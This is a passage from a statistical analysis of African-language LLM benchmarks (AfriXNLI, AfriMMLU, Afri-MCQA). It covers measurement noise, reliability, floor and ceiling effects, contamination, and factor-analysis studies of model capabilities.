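The argument about cultural knowledge arguably needs only an upper bound on the correlation, rather than bounds on both sides, because it only has to rule out a strong positive correlation. For AfriXNLI and Afri-MCQA, the upper end of the 90% interval is 0.74 for Gemma 3n 2B, which rules out very little. It is lower for Gemini (0.40) and Qwen 3B (0.28) because their observed correlations are negative. Those two limits would be useful if the scores were sound, but Gemini's depends on the doubtful Zulu and Sesotho results,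 and Qwen 3B's depends on AfriXNLI scores close to chance.

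## How noise, guessing and unequal questions distort a correlation

Significance tests allow for the small number of languages, but they treat each language's score as exact. A score depends on which questions happened to be in the set, how often the model guessed correctly, how hard one country's questions were and how the researchers worded the prompt. Some of these influences weaken a correlation and others strengthen it, and testing more languages does not remove them.

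### Spearman's formula

In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman, after whom the rank correlation is named, worked out how random error weakens a correlation. His starting point was to treat each observed score as a true score plus an error:

$$x = T_x + e_x, \qquad y = T_y + e_y$$

For a benchmark, the true score is the average accuracy the model would get over many equivalent sets of questions. Suppose that the errors are unrelated to the true scores and to each other. They then have no effect, on average, on the covariance, which measures how far x and y vary together, but they do add to the variance of each score:

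$$\text{Cov}(x,y) = \text{Cov}(T_x,T_y), \qquad \text{Var}(x) = \text{Var}(T_x) + \text{Var}(e_x)$$

Reliability is the share of the variation in scores that is not measurement noise, so $R_x = \text{Var}(T_x)/\text{Var}(x)$. Dividing the covariance by the two observed standard deviations gives

$$r_{observed} = \frac{\text{Cov}(T_x,T_y)}{\sqrt{\text{Var}(x)\,\text{Var}(y)}} = r_{true}\sqrt{R_x R_y}$$

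Noise in benchmark scores weakens the correlation between them, which statisticians call attenuation. If the true correlation is 0.8 and both benchmarks have a reliability of 0.7, the observed correlation will be around 0.56. The textbook *An Introduction to the theory of statistics* points out that more observations do not correct this. Here each observation is a language, so testing a hundred languages would give a narrow interval around 0.56, not 0.8. Adding questions in each language would bring the observed correlation closer to 0.8 by making each score less noisy.

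### How reliable the Afri-MCQA scores are

The preprint gives enough detail to estimate one of the two reliabilities. Qwen2.5-Omni 7B's native-language scores on Afri-MCQA have a variance of 19.1 squared percentage points over the 15 languages. Some of this is luck in which questions the writers chose. For a model with an accuracy of p on N questions, the variance due to luck is about p(1 - p)/N:

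$$\frac{0.313 \times 0.687}{500} = 0.00043$$

That is 4.3 squared percentage points, or a standard deviation of about 2.1 points. The reliability is therefore roughly 1 - 4.3/19.1 = 0.77.

The same calculation for the ten languages that Afri-MCQA shares with the controls gives these figures:

| Model | Variance of scores | Variance from luck | Reliability | Reliability without outlying languages |
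|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3n 2B | 26.4 | 4.8 | 0.82 | 0.34 (without Kinyarwanda) |
| Gemma 3n 4B | 27.1 | 4.8 | 0.82 | 0.45 (without Kinyarwanda) |
| Qwen2.5-Omni 3B | 16.3 | 4.3 | 0.74 | 0.49 (without Kinyarwanda) |
| Qwen2.5-Omni 7B | 19.9 | 4.3 | 0.78 | 0.69 (without Kinyarwanda) |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 51.1 | 3.6 | 0.93 | 0.43 (without Zulu and Sesotho) |

The reassuring figures in the fourth column depend on one or two languages with unusual scores. Without those languages, much of the remaining variation is luck. This matters for the published correlations because they use ranks. An outlying language reliably ranks first or last, but the order of the others may change with a new set of questions. For example, Gemini's scores in Kinyarwanda, Hausa, Luganda and Yoruba all lie between 81.2% and 82.6%, so the order of those four languages means very little.

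Even these estimates are probably too high. The formula treats the questions as independent, but writers could ask up to three about one photograph, and a model that doesn't recognise the photograph may miss all three. Reliability also measures only whether a result would repeat, so faulty scores can raise it. Gemini has the highest figure in the table because of its low scores in Zulu and Sesotho, the two scores most likely to be faulty.

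The reliability of the AfriXNLI scores is harder to estimate without scores for each language. Tiwari, Ogunremu and colleagues (2026), in *Sample-Size Scaling of the African Languages NLI Evaluation*, tested two models on random subsets of 50 to 500 AfriXNLI test questions. Accuracy varied a lot between small subsets and levelled off at about 300 questions, which they recommend as a minimum. But each language has only 600 test questions, so large subsets share most of their questions and their scores vary less than those of separate sets would. At an accuracy of 45%, chance alone would still give scores a standard deviation of 2.9 points with 300 separate questions and 2.0 points with 600.

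Two points of noise matter little for a 40-point gap between Gemini and a small model, but they could account for a two-point gap between Hausa and Yoruba. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) cites an industry analysis of MMLU and two other popular benchmarks in which many published gaps between models were within the noise.

### Correcting for noise

Rearranging Spearman's formula gives an estimate of the true correlation, which is the observed correlation divided by $\sqrt{R_x R_y}$. This is called the correction for attenuation. The formula is for Pearson correlations, but using rank correlations instead makes little difference here. For large samples that follow a bell curve, the Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Spearman coefficient of rank correlation* gives 2 sin(πρ/6) as an estimate of the Pearson correlation, where ρ is the rank correlation. This changes a ρ of 0.316 to only 0.329.

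The bigger problem is that the correction depends on reliabilities that nobody knows well. For Qwen 7B, the published correlation between AfriXNLI and Afri-MCQA is 0.316. If AfriXNLI has a reliability of 0.5 for this model, the corrected value is 0.51, but if the reliability is 0.1, the corrected value is 1.13, which is impossible for a correlation.

Simulations also produce impossible values. *Why many studies of individual differences with inhibition tasks may not localize correlations* simulated psychological tests with a true correlation of 0.80 and realistic amounts of noise, and the corrected correlations ranged from 0.38 to 1.72. *Tracing Psychometric Inference in Large Language Models* (2026) used questionnaire answers from 272 people in Taiwan. Its reliability estimates for short scales were too low, so the correction raised the correlations too much.

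Correcting for unreliability raises the estimated correlation but also widens its interval, so it does not reduce the uncertainty from having few languages. For Gemma 3n 4B, the correlation between AfriXNLI and Afri-MCQA is 0.636, with an interval from -0.13 to 0.93. With reliabilities of 0.9 and 0.82, the corrected estimate is 0.74, and its interval, from -0.15 to 1.08, still includes zero.

All of this assumes that the errors on the two benchmarks are unrelated. *Corruption of the Pearson correlation coefficient by measurement error* shows that related errors, which Spearman's formula does not cover, can make an observed correlation either too high or too low. In a machine learning example from *Measured or Real?* (2026), the errors in two scores for the same training examples correlated at 0.28 when both scores came from the same training run. The paper's remedy is to take the two scores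 from different runs.

Translation may cause a similar problem for the two controls, AfriXNLI and AfriMMLU. Language coordinators oversaw the translation of both, so one careless translator or coordinator could lower a language's scores on both tests. This would raise the correlation between the controls without affecting Afri-MCQA. A second team could translate a sample of the questions to check for this.

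### Guessing and the floor

Guessing adds noise and compresses the differences between languages. Suppose a model knows the answers to 10% of the questions on average, with a standard deviation of 4 points between languages. If it had to write its own answers, luck would add a variance of 1.8 over 500 questions, and the reliability would be 16 / 17.8 = 0.90.

With four options, the model also gets a quarter of the remaining questions right by guessing. Its average rises to 32.5%, close to the Qwen models' averages on Afri-MCQA. But the differences between languages shrink by a quarter, to a standard deviation of 3 points, and the variance from luck grows to 4.4. The reliability falls to 9 / 13.4 = 0.67, although the model can still answer the same share of questions without guessing.

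A floor effect occurs when scores are too low to distinguish the models or languages being compared. On AfriXNLI, guessing gives 33.3% on average, and Qwen 7B and 3B average 34.3% and 36.7% respectively in the African languages. With 600 questions, a score must reach about 37% for its 95% confidence interval to exclude chance. If a model guessed in all ten languages, its best and worst scores would still typically differ by about six points.

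Qwen 7B's average AfriXNLI score could arise in different ways. If its true accuracy were spread evenly between 33.3% and 35.3% across the ten languages, the reliability of its scores would be only about 0.08, and even a perfect true correlation with Afri-MCQA would appear as roughly 0.25. If the model instead scored 43.3% in one language and guessed in the other nine, the reliability would be about 0.73, but the order of those nine languages would still be due to chance.

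An average can easily hide languages in which a model does not score clearly above chance. Ogunade (2026), in *Structure, Association, and Decision Value*, tested MiniLM, a small model trained for inference between sentences, on 15 African languages in AfriXNLI. MiniLM averaged 41.0%, well above both Qwen models, but was clearly above chance in only 11 of the languages. The weak correlations for the Qwen models are therefore poor evidence about whether language ability affects answers to cultural questions.

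Removing the answer options stops models from gaining points by choosing one at random, but weak models then answer few questions correctly. Tonja and colleagues also asked the Afri-MCQA questions without options and had GPT-4o-mini judge the answers. In the African languages, Gemma 3n 2B averaged 1.8% and Qwen 7B 2.7%. Most of their scores are close to zero, so easier questions would separate the languages better.

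### Ceilings and restricted range

The opposite problem, a ceiling effect, arises when a model answers nearly everything correctly. Suppose a future model averages 95% on AfriMMLU, with a true standard deviation of 1 point between languages. Luck would add about as much variation again, so reliability would be about 0.5. The correlation with other benchmarks could then fall as models improve, even if the scores still depend on the same ability. Faulty translations and wrong answer keys would make this worse, because they would cause a larger share of the remaining mistakes.

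Floors and ceilings restrict the range of scores, and so can the choice of languages. The Personality Project's account of Spearman's work lists restricted range among the reasons he gave for earlier failures to find correlations between mental tests and ratings of intelligence. People of similar ability differ little on either measure, so other influences account for a larger share of the remaining differences.

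Suppose two benchmarks have a correlation of 0.8 across all African languages. With both scores scaled to a variance of 1, the first accounts for 0.64 of the variance in the second, and other influences account for 0.36. Now suppose a researcher picks languages that vary only half as much on the first benchmark. Its contribution falls to a quarter, 0.16, but the other influences still contribute 0.36. The correlation becomes

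$$\sqrt{\frac{0.16}{0.16+0.36}} \approx 0.55$$

Tonja and colleagues chose widely spoken languages for Afri-MCQA, which probably leaves out many languages on which models perform worst. IrokoBench includes smaller languages such as Ewe and Wolof, but Afri-MCQA has no questions in them. The correlation over the ten shared languages may therefore understate the correlation over African languages in general. The comparison between the controls may include English, which would have the opposite effect.

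### When some countries have easier questions

Larger question sets reduce sampling noise, but they don't reduce differences in difficulty between countries' questions. When the questions were asked in English, Gemma 3n 4B correctly answered 74.5% of those from Lesotho but only 40.5% of those in the Ethiopian Amharic set. Skill in Sesotho or Amharic can't explain this 34-point gap.

Gemma 3n 4B scored 42.8% on questions in Amharic, slightly higher than on the same questions in English. Someone who saw only the native-language score might be misled into concluding that the model reads Amharic badly.

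Tonja and colleagues list a single annotator for each language. A strict or imaginative writer can therefore make a whole country's set harder, and more questions from the same person would not change that. *Ask Which, Not How Good* describes a similar limit for benchmarks in which one model judges the answers. If judges differ in which systems they favour, using a single judge limits reliability however many questions are added. For Afri-MCQA, the solution would be several writers per country.

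Differences in difficulty can hide a real link with AfriXNLI. Take Gemma 3n 4B, whose native-language scores have a variance of 27.1 over the shared languages, of which 4.8 is luck. Suppose that half of the remaining 22.3 comes from language ability and half from unrelated differences in difficulty. Even if AfriXNLI measured language ability perfectly, its correlation with Afri-MCQA would be only

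$$\sqrt{\frac{11.15}{27.1}} \approx 0.64$$

The published value for this model happens to be 0.636. The even split is an assumption, so the match is not evidence that language ability explains half of the variation. But it shows that a moderate correlation does not have to mean that language ability plays a moderate role.

Differences in difficulty could also make the link look stronger than it is. If the writers for languages with a lot of web text happened to set easier questions, Afri-MCQA and AfriXNLI scores would rise together partly because of those easier questions. With ten languages, this pattern could be strong by chance.

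The difference between Gemma 3n 4B's English and native-language scores is a poor measure of the language problem, because subtracting one from the other doesn't remove the effect of question difficulty. Over the ten shared languages, the loss has a Pearson correlation of 0.89 with the English score, so it still mostly reflects how easy each country's questions are. The model lost 38.2 points in Sesotho, while a loss of 15.5 points in Amharic would have brought it down to chance level. Comparing individual answers would avoid some of this problem, because a researcher could take only the questions the model gets right in English and count how many it also gets right in the African language.

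### Prompts, formats and repeated values

A small change to the prompt can also change how the languages rank. Leaving out the name of the country lowered Gemma 3n 4B's score from 38.4% to 30.7% in Yoruba and from 37.5% to 31.6% in Twi, while its scores in the other eight shared languages changed by less than three points. Although the photographs, questions and options were the same, the Spearman correlation between the two sets of scores is only 0.77, so Afri-MCQA scores can't be expected to match AfriXNLI scores very closely.

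Gemini's Zulu and Sesotho scores fell much further, by about 22 and 18 points, when the prompt left out the country name. These languages were already in the last two places, so the rank correlation between Gemini's scores with the two prompts is still 0.90 and doesn't reflect how unstable those two scores are.

The version without answer options gives another reason to distrust Gemini's multiple-choice score in Zulu. Zulu ranked last of the ten shared languages with options but third without them, at 44.5%. Sesotho was near the bottom in both versions, so its low score may have a different cause. Across all ten languages, the rank correlation between the two versions is -0.04, which means that Gemini's ranking of languages with options was almost unrelated to its ranking without them, even though the questions were the same.

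Some of that disagreement may come from the judging. A correct open answer can be worded differently from the writer's answer, and this may happen more often in some languages. Still, the result makes Gemini's negative correlations with the controls weaker evidence that cultural knowledge and language ability are separate. The language ranking on Afri-MCQA seems to depend too much on how the researchers asked the questions.

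With nine languages, a single misplaced score can do a lot of damage. Imagine that two benchmarks rank nine languages identically, so ρ = 1. If one language then moves k places on one benchmark, its squared rank difference is k², and each of the k languages it passes moves by one place. The correlation becomes

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6(k^2+k)}{9 \times 80} = 1 - \frac{k^2+k}{120}$$

| Places moved by one language | New ρ |
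|---|---|
| 1 | 0.98 |
| 2 | 0.95 |
| 4 | 0.83 |
| 7 | 0.53 |
| 8 | 0.40 |

When languages are ranked by Gemini's scores, Zulu's position differs by seven places between the two versions of Afri-MCQA. A move of that size could turn a perfect correlation into a moderate one. If the correlation is already imperfect, the same move can lower or raise it, depending on where the language ranks on the other benchmark.

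The preprint also repeats some values in different rows. Gemma 3n 2B has an English score of 56.92% for both the Ugandan and Rwandan questions, and Gemma 3n 4B has 60.48% for both. The open-weight models' other Ugandan scores correspond to whole numbers of correct answers out of 519, but these two do not. They correspond to 304 and 323 correct answers out of 534, the number of questions that fits the Rwandan scores.

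Anyone reusing the English scores should check these rows against the conference version or the original answers. The repeated values do not affect the published correlations, which use native-language scores. The calculation of Gemma 3n 4B's drop in score from English to the native language does include them, but leaving out Luganda would barely change the result.

### Sentence pairs that models may have seen before

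AfriXNLI scores can also be too high because a model has already seen the questions and answers, a problem known as contamination. Ogunade compared the 1,050 English sentence pairs in AfriXNLI with XNLI, the older dataset they came from, and found 1,047 of them word for word in XNLI's evaluation data. Both datasets also include French and Swahili. XNLI's evaluation data is meant for testing models, but some developers have used part of it for training.

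Ogunade checked for this by comparing a model's scores on AfriXNLI's development and test questions. A model that had learned only the general skill should do about equally well on both sets. The documentation for the model mDeBERTa lists XNLI's development questions among its training data. On AfriXNLI, mDeBERTa scored 100% on the English development questions and 89.0% on the English test questions. In Swahili, it scored 99.3% and 74.2%.

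Another model, XLM-R-large, scored 100% on the English test questions and 97.8% on the Swahili ones, but averaged 52.3% in the 15 African languages outside XNLI. Ogunade thinks the model may also have been trained on the test questions, but its documentation does not specify which parts of XNLI were used. The Swahili score is hard to explain otherwise, because the model did much worse in every comparable language.

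None of the five models in the Afri-MCQA comparison shows such an obvious sign. Their English scores on AfriXNLI range from 65.7% to 89.7%, so they have not memorised the whole test. They may still have seen part of it, because XNLI has been public since 2018. That would raise their English scores more than their African-language scores and exaggerate how much accuracy they lose because of the language.

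The ten shared languages are all outside the direct overlap, so contamination should affect their correlations less. Contamination would matter more if the extra case in the comparison between the controls were English, French or Swahili. Ogunade also warns that the other translations are not entirely free of contamination, because a model may have seen the same sentence pair in English and carried the answer over.

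A model could do this best in the languages it reads best. MMLU's English questions are also public, so remembered answers might raise a model's Hausa scores on both controls more than its Twi scores. Afri-MCQA uses newly written questions, which the models are less likely to have seen. Memory could therefore explain part of the stronger correlation between the controls. Testing the same models on newly written sentence pairs and exam questions in these languages would show how large that part is.

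## What studies of many models have found

Five models and three benchmarks are too few to show whether a single ability underlies the scores. Other researchers have collected scores for dozens or hundreds of models on ten or more benchmarks, mostly in English, and used factor analysis to look for shared abilities. Factor analysis is a way to check whether a few unobserved variables could account for all the correlations among a set of tests.

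### The common-factor model

Each unobserved variable is called a common factor. In the simplest version there is only one, and a model's score on test j is

$$\text{score}_j = \lambda_j F + e_j$$

Here F is the factor, $\lambda_j$ is the test's loading (how strongly its score depends on F), and $e_j$ is a remainder that affects only this test and includes noise. *From Benchmarks to Skills* (2025) applies this method with tasks as the test items and language models as the people taking the test, and describes the analogy as mathematical rather than cognitive.

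Suppose the scores and the factor all have a variance of 1, and the remainders are unrelated to F and to each other. Two tests then have nothing in common except F, so their correlation is the product of their loadings:

$$r_{12} = \lambda_1\lambda_2$$

Three tests with loadings of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5 would have correlations of 0.72, 0.45 and 0.40. The calculation also works backwards, because the second and third loadings cancel in

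$$\lambda_1^2 = \frac{r_{12}\,r_{13}}{r_{23}}$$

For Gemma 3n 2B, the three published correlations give AfriXNLI a loading of √(0.684 × 0.261 / 0.373) = 0.69. The same calculation for every model, treating the Spearman correlations as if they were Pearson correlations, gives these loadings:

| Model | AfriXNLI | AfriMMLU | Afri-MCQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3n 2B | 0.69 | 0.99 | 0.38 |
| Gemma 3n 4B | 1.10 | 0.80 | 0.58 |
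| Qwen2.5-Omni 3B | no solution | no solution | no solution |
| Qwen2.5-Omni 7B | 0.53 | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.96 | 0.86 | -0.26 |

The loadings for Gemma 3n 2B reproduce its three correlations exactly, but this is not evidence for a single factor. With three loadings and only three correlations, the fit would be exact even if two or more separate abilities had produced the scores. The loadings are also hard to believe, since a loading of 0.99 would leave about 2% of the variation in AfriMMLU scores for noise and everything else specific to that test.

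Two of the models give impossible results. A loading of 1.10 would mean that the factor accounts for more than 100% of the variation in AfriXNLI. For Qwen 3B, one correlation is negative and the other two are positive, a pattern that no three loadings can produce. But with only nine or ten languages, chance can produce such results even when a single factor is the right explanation.

A fourth test makes a single factor testable, because there are then six correlations and only four loadings. The four tests can be split into two pairs in three ways. For each split, multiplying the correlations within the two pairs should give the same number:

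$$r_{12}r_{34} = r_{13}r_{24} = r_{14}r_{23} = \lambda_1\lambda_2\lambda_3\lambda_4$$

*AfroBench* (Ojo, Ogundepo and colleagues, 2023), a collection of African-language tests that has since been updated, reports enough scores to calculate correlations across models. It tested twelve models on 15 tasks, including AfriXNLI, translated MMLU questions, reading comprehension and mathematics. Its MMLU score combines AfriMMLU with another translation that covers three African languages. The correlations below are new calculations from its average scores, with each model as one data point.

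| How the four tasks are paired | Correlations | Product |
|---|---|---|
| AfriXNLI with MMLU, reading with mathematics | 0.87 and 0.71 | 0.62 |
| AfriXNLI with mathematics, MMLU with reading | 0.83 and 0.77 | 0.64 |
| AfriXNLI with reading, MMLU with mathematics | 0.77 and 0.99 | 0.76 |

The third product is larger than the other two. Either the two tests of understanding text share something beyond a general factor, or MMLU and mathematics do. With only twelve models, this is at most weak evidence against a single factor, but the test is at least one that a single-factor explanation can fail.

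### Choosing the number of factors

With many tests, a researcher also has to decide how many factors to use, and usually starts with the eigenvalues of the correlation table. Each eigenvalue is the amount of variation that one weighted combination of the tests accounts for, in units of a single test's variation, so the eigenvalues add up to the number of tests.

The Kaiser rule keeps every factor with an eigenvalue above 1, since a factor should account for more variance than a single test does. In small samples, the rule keeps too many factors. If 29 models had random scores on 27 tasks, about ten eigenvalues would exceed 1, and the largest would be about 3.5.

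Parallel analysis accounts for this. The researcher generates many sets of random scores with the same number of models and tests, and keeps only the factors whose eigenvalues are larger than the corresponding random ones. With 156 models and ten tests, for example, the second-largest random eigenvalue is typically about 1.3. A second factor with an eigenvalue of 1.1 would therefore be kept under the Kaiser rule but not under parallel analysis.

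Neither rule checks whether the chosen factors reproduce the correlations. Researchers use fit indices for that, such as the Tucker-Lewis index (TLI), for which 0.95 is a common minimum. Parallel analysis can indicate one factor even when a one-factor model fits the scores badly, as happened in one of the early studies of language models.

### From three factors to one

In *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023) analysed the scores of 29 models on 27 tasks from HELM, a large collection of English tests. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) calls this the first study of its kind. The average correlation between tasks was 0.56. A plot of the eigenvalues suggested three or four factors, and a method that balances fit against simplicity suggested three. Burnell and colleagues interpreted the three as comprehension,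 reasoning and language modelling, which is the ability to predict the next piece of a text.

The three factors accounted for 82% of the variation but fitted the data poorly, with a TLI of 0.61. Burnell and colleagues attributed the poor fit to the small sample and repeated the analysis with a Bayesian method better suited to small samples, which also gave three factors.

But a second method cannot make up for a lack of variety among the models. On the reasoning factor, two versions of InstructGPT scored 3.58 and 3.11, and the next-best model scored 1.04. Those two account for 78% of the variation in reasoning scores across all 29 models, so two closely related models provide much of the evidence for a separate reasoning factor. Gemini similarly dominates the correlations across the five Afri-MCQA models.

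Ilić and Gignac (2024), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, used a far larger sample. They started with 3,862 models from a public leaderboard and removed near-duplicates, leaving 591. The correlations between their 12 tests were all positive, ranging from 0.35 to 0.99 with an average of 0.73. Correlations between human mental tests usually average 0.45 to 0.50.

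The expected structure, four separate abilities under a general one, produced negative variances, which are impossible. Parallel analysis then suggested one factor, but this gave a TLI of only 0.81. Two factors gave 0.87, with one loading above 1. The structure that finally fitted had a general factor behind all 12 tests, a weaker second factor for knowledge and reading, and three extra links between pairs of similar tests. Its TLI was 0.98, and the general factor accounted for 65.6% of the variation.

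Ilić and Gignac added some of these pieces after seeing where simpler versions failed, so the good fit needs confirmation on other data. Nine of the 12 tests came from MMLU and none required spatial ability. Ilić and Gignac acknowledge that using such similar tests may have made the general factor look stronger.

These two studies are now mostly of historical interest, because the models they cover are several generations old. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) analysed published scores for 156 newer models on ten benchmarks. Parallel analysis suggested one factor, which accounted for 75% of the variation in scores.

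| Study | Models | Tests | Average r | Factors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burnell and colleagues | 29 | 27 | 0.56 | three, moderately correlated |
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | 0.73 | one general, one narrower |
| Haznitrama and colleagues | 156 | 10 | about 0.75 | one |

The last average is a new calculation from the ten loadings. These range from 0.77 for Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult questions, to 0.94 for GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science. With one factor, the expected correlation between two tests is the product of their loadings. For GPQA Diamond and LiveCodeBench, a programming test with a loading of 0.93, it is 0.943 × 0.926 = 0.87.

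Haznitrama and colleagues report the loadings but no fit index. Parallel analysis also suggested one factor in Ilić and Gignac's data, but a one-factor model fitted those data badly. The 75% figure shows that these benchmarks share a strong general factor, but not that it is the only factor.

The findings of one factor and of three also contradict each other less than they seem to. Burnell and colleagues' factors correlate with each other at 0.22 to 0.51, so they could share a higher-level general factor. Their tasks also included direct tests of next-word prediction, which the other two studies left out. Adding or removing a type of test can create or eliminate a factor even when the models stay the same.

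Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, assumed a single factor from the start. They gave each of 179 models one capability number, gave each of 38 benchmarks a difficulty and a slope, and fitted an S-shaped curve to 1,324 scores. For benchmarks with more than 40 scores, the curve accounted for 81% of the variation on average. They do not believe that one number fully describes a model. For example, Claude models did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a programming test. On GeoBench, a test that uses images, several Claude models did worse than predicted, while Gemini models tended to do better.

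### What the English results suggest about AfriMMLU

Some of these English results matter for using AfriMMLU as a control for language understanding. In Burnell and colleagues' first analysis, MMLU loaded 0.64 on reasoning and 0.45 on comprehension. Their Bayesian analysis, which assigns each task to one factor, assigned MMLU to reasoning. An English MMLU score therefore reflects more than how well a model understands the questions.

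Correlations also vary between MMLU subjects. Ilić and Gignac's tests included elementary mathematics, international law and global facts, which are three of the five subjects in AfriMMLU. Their three tests of factual knowledge, including one that covered international law and another that covered global facts, correlated with each other at 0.98 to 0.99. One of their elementary-mathematics tests correlated with the knowledge tests at only 0.55 to 0.59.

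This mathematics test had just 41 questions, so noise lowered its correlations. Ilić and Gignac give its reliability as 0.87, and correcting for noise in both kinds of test raises the correlations to between 0.60 and 0.64, still far below 0.98. A total AfriMMLU score therefore probably combines at least two abilities that differ from model to model even in English.

### Multilingual benchmarks and human preferences

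There is much less evidence from other languages. The largest comparison is in *The Bitter Lesson Learned from 2,000+ Multilingual Benchmarks* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025), which is mostly a survey of 2,024 studies published from 2021 to 2024 but also includes an experiment with 30 open-weight models. Wu and colleagues ranked the models on eight benchmarks in Chinese, French, German, Spanish and Russian, then correlated each ranking with the models' ranking by people's votes on Chatbot Arena.

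The table gives the lowest and highest Spearman correlation for three of the benchmarks. The 95% intervals were calculated for this report using Bonett and Wright's formula for 30 models. MGSM is a set of translated school mathematics problems.

| Benchmark | Lowest correlation | Highest correlation |
|---|---|---|
| XNLI | 0.23 in Chinese (-0.14 to 0.55) | 0.59 in Russian (0.26 to 0.79) |
| MMLU, machine-translated | 0.30 in Russian (-0.07 to 0.60) | 0.47 in Chinese (0.12 to 0.72) |
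| MGSM | 0.71 in Russian (0.44 to 0.86) | 0.86 in Chinese (0.68 to 0.94) |

In Chinese, MGSM scores clearly correlate more strongly with people's votes than XNLI scores do. By Meng and colleagues' test, the gap is more than three standard errors even if MGSM and XNLI scores are unrelated. In Russian, the correlations are 0.71 for MGSM and 0.59 for XNLI, and that gap would be significant only if scores on the two benchmarks correlated above about 0.9.

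The same 30 models appear in every comparison, so the five languages do not provide five independent confirmations. The models' Chatbot Arena scores, which the paper lists by language, have a Spearman correlation of 0.97 between French and German and 0.85 between Chinese and French. If the sample happens to include models with unusual XNLI scores, the result will be similarly unusual in several languages.

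Wu and colleagues conclude that good human translation helps, because Global-MMLU, which they describe as human-translated, matched the votes more closely than machine-translated MMLU did in all five languages. But the differences are between 0.004 and 0.028, and none would be statistically significant even if the two versions correlated at 0.99.

The paper also concludes that translated benchmarks are not enough and local ones are crucial. CMMLU, a set of questions from Chinese exams, had a correlation of 0.68 with Chinese votes, compared with 0.47 and 0.49 for the two translated versions of MMLU. The 95% interval for CMMLU, 0.39 to 0.85, overlaps heavily with the others, but the differences could still be significant because all three correlations use the same models and votes. The difference between CMMLU and Global-MMLU is significant if their scores correlate above about 0.8. That is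 plausible for two exam-style tests in the same language, but the paper doesn't report the correlation between them.

Even a significant difference would not show that translation is the problem, because CMMLU and MMLU also have different questions. ARC, a set of science questions machine-translated with Google Translate, correlated at 0.82 with the Chinese votes, higher than CMMLU did. On Fisher's scale, ARC's lead over CMMLU is as large as CMMLU's lead over machine-translated MMLU. A fairer comparison would also measure how well English MMLU scores correlate with English speakers' votes. If that correlation were just as low, translation could not be the cause.

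The third conclusion is that reasoning depends less on language, which would explain why scores on mathematics and science benchmarks correlate with the votes in every language. That may be right, but a benchmark's correlation with votes does not measure how well it tests language. Between 30% and 45% of the user requests that Wu and colleagues examined were writing tasks, so XNLI could measure comprehension accurately and still poorly predict which model people prefer for writing a letter.

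The study gives limited support for the idea that Afri-MCQA measures something translated benchmarks miss. It makes only one comparison between local and translated exams, in a language with an enormous amount of text online, and it includes no African languages.

### Correlations between tasks in other languages

Models that do well on a test in English usually do well on the same test in another major language. *Why We Build Local Large Language Models* (2024) compared 35 Japanese and multilingual models and found a correlation of 0.91 between MMLU and its Japanese version. With 35 models, the 95% interval is 0.83 to 0.95. Arithmetic and programming tests also correlated strongly with their Japanese versions, which suggests that models can apply skills learned from English text when working in Japanese. Some other tasks followed a different pattern and may depend on something else. The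 paper acknowledges that the correlations may be too high because the Japanese tests derive from the English ones.

For African languages, Ojo and colleagues' scores offer a rough check on the across-model correlation of 0.89 between AfriXNLI and AfriMMLU in the 2026 data. Their twelve models give 0.87 for AfriXNLI and MMLU, with an interval from 0.60 to 0.96. But two of the twelve, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, are far ahead of the others on both tests:

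| Models included | Number | r between AfriXNLI and MMLU | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 12 | 0.87 | 0.60 to 0.96 |
| Without GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro | 10 | 0.36 | -0.35 to 0.81 |
| Also without Aya-101 | 9 | 0.70 | 0.07 to 0.93 |

The strong correlation mainly reflects the gap between the best commercial models and all the others, as with Gemini 2.5 Pro in the 2026 data. Removing one more model, Aya-101, then nearly doubles the correlation.

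Aya-101, which was trained on about 100 languages, has very uneven scores. Among the ten open-weight models, it scored highest on both AfriXNLI (51.5%) and reading comprehension (60.7%), but it got only 30.9% on MMLU and 4.4% on mathematics. Gemma 2 27B scored lower than Aya-101 on AfriXNLI and reading comprehension but much higher on MMLU (40.5%) and mathematics (27.0%). A model can evidently be relatively good at understanding African languages and poor at answering exam questions in them. This is a better reason to doubt AfriMMLU as a measure of comprehension than any of the correlations, though it comes from one model, and Ojo and colleagues report only each model's best result from five prompts.

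The strong general factor in English may also not extend to every kind of multilingual test. The variance shares from Uppadhyay and colleagues imply that, across models, scores on reasoning benchmarks correlate with each other much more weakly than scores on benchmarks of knowledge and understanding do.

### When the data points are languages

The factor studies above all use models as data points, but the argument about cultural knowledge is about differences between languages within one model. A strong general factor across models, like a correlation across models, could occur with any pattern across languages.

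Uppadhyay and colleagues provide some evidence about languages. For each of four benchmarks, they measured how far their seven models agreed on which languages were easier, using Kendall's W, which runs from 0 for no agreement to 1 for identical rankings. With m models, W converts to the average Spearman correlation between pairs of models:

$$\bar{\rho} = \frac{mW-1}{m-1}$$

| Benchmark | Languages | W | Average ρ between two models |
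|---|---|---|---|
| Belebele, reading comprehension | 62 | 0.70 | 0.65 |
| Global-MMLU, exam questions | 15 | 0.73 | 0.68 |
| GSM8K-Indic, mathematics | 11 | 0.81 | 0.78 |
| BoolQ-Indic, yes-or-no questions | 11 | 0.81 | 0.78 |

Different models therefore tend to score lower in the same languages on a given benchmark. This doesn't show that the languages rank similarly on two benchmarks, because each row covers only one. For example, faulty translations in one language would lower every model's score in that language on that benchmark and raise W.

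A factor analysis over languages would need at least four benchmarks and far more languages than the ten that AfriXNLI, AfriMMLU and Afri-MCQA share. *The AI Language Proficiency Monitor* (Pomerenke, Nothnagel and Ostermann, 2025) describes a public platform that could provide data for one. The platform tests models in up to 200 languages on translation, question answering, mathematics and reasoning. If two of its tasks covered all 200, a correlation of 0.5 between them would have a 95% confidence interval of only 0.39 to 0.60.

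Such a factor might still reflect the amount of training text rather than an ability. Ojo and colleagues found that average scores among the African languages were highest for Swahili, which has more than 2.4 gigabytes of web text, and lowest for Wolof, which has 5 megabytes.

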